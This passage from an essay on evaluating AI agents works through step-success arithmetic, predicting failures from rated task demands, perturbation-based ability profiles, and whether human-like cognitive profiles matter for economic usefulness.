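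Real steps usually aren't independent, since a confusing brief can cause trouble at every step, but the conclusion doesn't depend much on independence. With the weak step at 50%, the task's highest possible success rate is 50%, which occurs if the agent fails other steps only in runs where it also fails the weak one. The lowest occurs if no two failures fall in the same run. The failure rates then add up to 50% + 19 × 1% = 69%, and the task succeeds 31% of the time. With the weak step at 95%, the range is 76% to 95%. So improving the weak step raises the task's success rate by at least 26 points however the failures are related, provided the other steps' success rates don't change.

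Agents can also notice a mistake and try again. Suppose the agent notices 80% of its failed steps and gets one more attempt at each, with the same chance of success as before. A step with success rate p then succeeds with probability:

p + 0.8 × (1 − p) × p

This raises the weak step from 50% to 70%, and the others from 99% to 99.8%.

| Assumption | Task success with the weak step at 50% | With the weak step at 95% |
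|---|---|---|
| Independent steps, no second attempts | 41% | 78% |
| Steps related in any way, no second attempts | 31% to 50% | 76% to 95% |
| Independent steps, most failures noticed and retried | 67% | 95% |
| The same, but retrying the weak step never helps | 48% | 91% |

Noticing mistakes therefore helps even if the agent is no better at the step itself. But it helps much less if the agent repeats the mistake, as the last row shows. The shadow agents, for instance, detected that something was wrong but kept revising the same weak papers.

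The arithmetic works only if evaluators can divide a task into steps and measure each one. In open-ended research, the agent chooses the steps, and a bad choice on the first day may make the later steps useless even if the agent carries them out perfectly.

### Predicting success from a task's demands

Evaluators can try to predict a failure before it happens. In *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power*, Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2025) wrote 18 rubrics for rating how much of various abilities and kinds of knowledge a question demands. They used a language model to rate questions from 63 tasks, and compared the ratings with the results of 15 language models.

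A question might need little attention, some knowledge of chemistry and a lot of logical reasoning, with each demand rated on its own scale. A model's ability on each scale is roughly the level of demand at which it succeeds half the time. A model that can handle hard chemistry but only moderate reasoning will probably fail this question because it requires more reasoning than the model can manage.

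METR's time horizon works in much the same way, but its only demand is task length, which was a poor predictor of results on the Remote Labor Index. Using more scales should improve such predictions.

Zhou and colleagues found that the ratings predicted success on individual questions better than two less transparent methods, one using numerical summaries of the text and the other using a language model trained to make the predictions. The advantage was largest on tasks and benchmarks the predictors hadn't seen. This is a stronger result than a correlation between two leaderboards, because someone with a new question can rate it and forecast whether a model will succeed before running the model.

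However, answering benchmark questions differs from running an errand for ten days. Nobody knew in advance that the App Store task would involve finding an old key after a long wait, so a rating made beforehand could easily have left that demand out. The method also shows only which abilities are associated with success, so it can't show what would happen if a developer improved one of them.

### Changing one property of a realistic task

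Upreti and colleagues propose keeping a realistic task but changing one property at a time. Each change, which they call a perturbation, tests a different aspect of how the agent works, and the results form a profile of five scores between 0 and 1.

| Aspect | Perturbation | Sign of weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Context sensitivity | Edit relevant or irrelevant details of the request | The agent ignores a change that matters or reacts to one that doesn't |
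| Continuity over time | Add contradictory facts, or delay the point at which a fact is needed | It forgets, or misses the contradiction |
| Coordination of tools and inputs | Remove tools or types of input | The full set works no better than the best single one |
| Adapting to feedback | Put different kinds of error into the tools' output | It responds to every error in the same way |
| Monitoring itself | Vary the difficulty, and include impossible tasks | Its confidence and effort hardly change |

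For example, an evaluator could give an agent the location of a password on the first day and a new location on the third, then see which one it uses on the ninth. To test self-monitoring, the evaluator could set a research question that the available data can't answer and let the agent report that. The agents in the shadow evaluations didn't have this option, because they had to produce a paper.

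This is closer to the diagnostic procedure than demand ratings are, because the evaluator changes something and observes the effect. But so far Upreti and colleagues have presented only a design, without experimental results, and their profiles of different types of agent are illustrative. Their main hypothesis is that agents with the same overall score can have different profiles, and that those differences will predict different failures in use. Testing this would require measuring the profiles first and then following the agents at work.

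They expect the cost to be modest, because each perturbation needs only one extra run of a task. This seems optimistic for a single task. If an agent succeeds 60% of the time and a perturbation has no effect, one normal run and one perturbed run will still give different results 48% of the time (2 × 0.6 × 0.4). Averaging over a large benchmark would solve the problem, but repeating a $1,000 task enough times would be expensive.

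The five aspects also overlap. In one example from Upreti and colleagues, a coding agent fixes a bug, sees a different test failure, and then overwrites its own fix. They count this as a failure of both continuity and adapting to feedback. Showing the agent a list of its earlier edits would help distinguish the two. If it still undid the fix, forgetting would be an unlikely explanation.

Perturbing a test also requires control over its environment. An evaluator can't ask Apple to contradict itself on the third day, so they would need a copy of its review system. Testing on that copy would be a realistic fixed benchmark, which makes it easier to find what caused a result but loses the surprises of a live setting.

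### Four combinations of results

Suppose evaluators have both a cognitive profile of a system and its results on real tasks.

| | Succeeds at real tasks | Fails at real tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Strong profile | It is probably capable across the range of abilities and jobs tested | The profile has missed something, or the setup got in the way |
| Weak profile | These tasks don't need the weak ability, or something makes up for it | The weakness may be the cause, but this needs an experiment |

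A strong profile combined with open-world success is the best evidence of general capability, though it covers only the kinds of work in the sample. Evaluators would still want to know how much people helped the system and how often it succeeds. Burnell and colleagues have published only hypothetical profiles, so it is too early to use their measure to place any system in this row.

If a system with a strong profile fails at real work, it may lack an ability that the tests left out, or be unable to combine the abilities it has. It may also have met an obstacle, such as a blocked website, or tend to give up early. The log is the best place to start looking for the cause. A single failure doesn't show that the profile is wrong, but repeated failures of the same kind would suggest that the tests don't measure what they are meant to.

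The C compiler shows that agents can succeed at a long programming project despite having no memory between sessions, since written notes made up for that weakness. This doesn't mean memory is unimportant, because a compiler comes with unusually clear tests and much of what an agent needs to know is in the code.

People are most likely to overinterpret a weak profile combined with a failure. A model with poor memory that fails a long job may have failed for a reason other than memory, as the agent with the lost login details perhaps did.

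### Success without a human-like profile

Someone who accepts the economic standard can object that attention to human abilities is irrelevant. If a system can do most jobs well, it doesn't matter whether it remembers things as people do or looks them up in a file.

AI systems already differ from people in basic ways. Burnell and colleagues observe that language models take in text directly, while people have to see, hear or feel it. They judge what a system accomplishes, not how, which answers part of the objection. But their ten faculties still come from the study of people, and a system could do useful work while scoring badly on several of them. Upreti and colleagues accept this for their own profile, noting that a program that only summarises documents needs little continuity or planning.

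A list of human abilities may omit the ones that matter most for machines. Scores on very different benchmarks rise together, and Epoch AI suggests that much of the gain may come from the length of text over which a system can reason coherently. If so, this single property might predict a system's performance better than ten human faculties do. Epoch AI also suggests that developers may be working on every domain at once, in which case no deeper factor explains the shared rise.

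Hendrycks and colleagues reply that workarounds are brittle and give an illusion of generality. Evaluators can test this claim on jobs where the workaround should stop helping. For example, an agent with good notes may remember every fact about a client but not learn the client's taste, which is hard to write down. If it does as well as a person would on the tenth job for that client, the weakness in its profile doesn't matter for this kind of work.

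The objection seems right about the economic standard, which counts results at work and doesn't require a human-like profile. It is less convincing as a reason to stop measuring abilities. Nobody can test a system on every job, so evaluators have to predict its performance on most jobs from other evidence. The jobs it has already done are a good basis for predicting its performance on similar ones. For a new kind of job, it also helps to know why the system succeeded at the old ones and whether the new one requires an ability it lacks.
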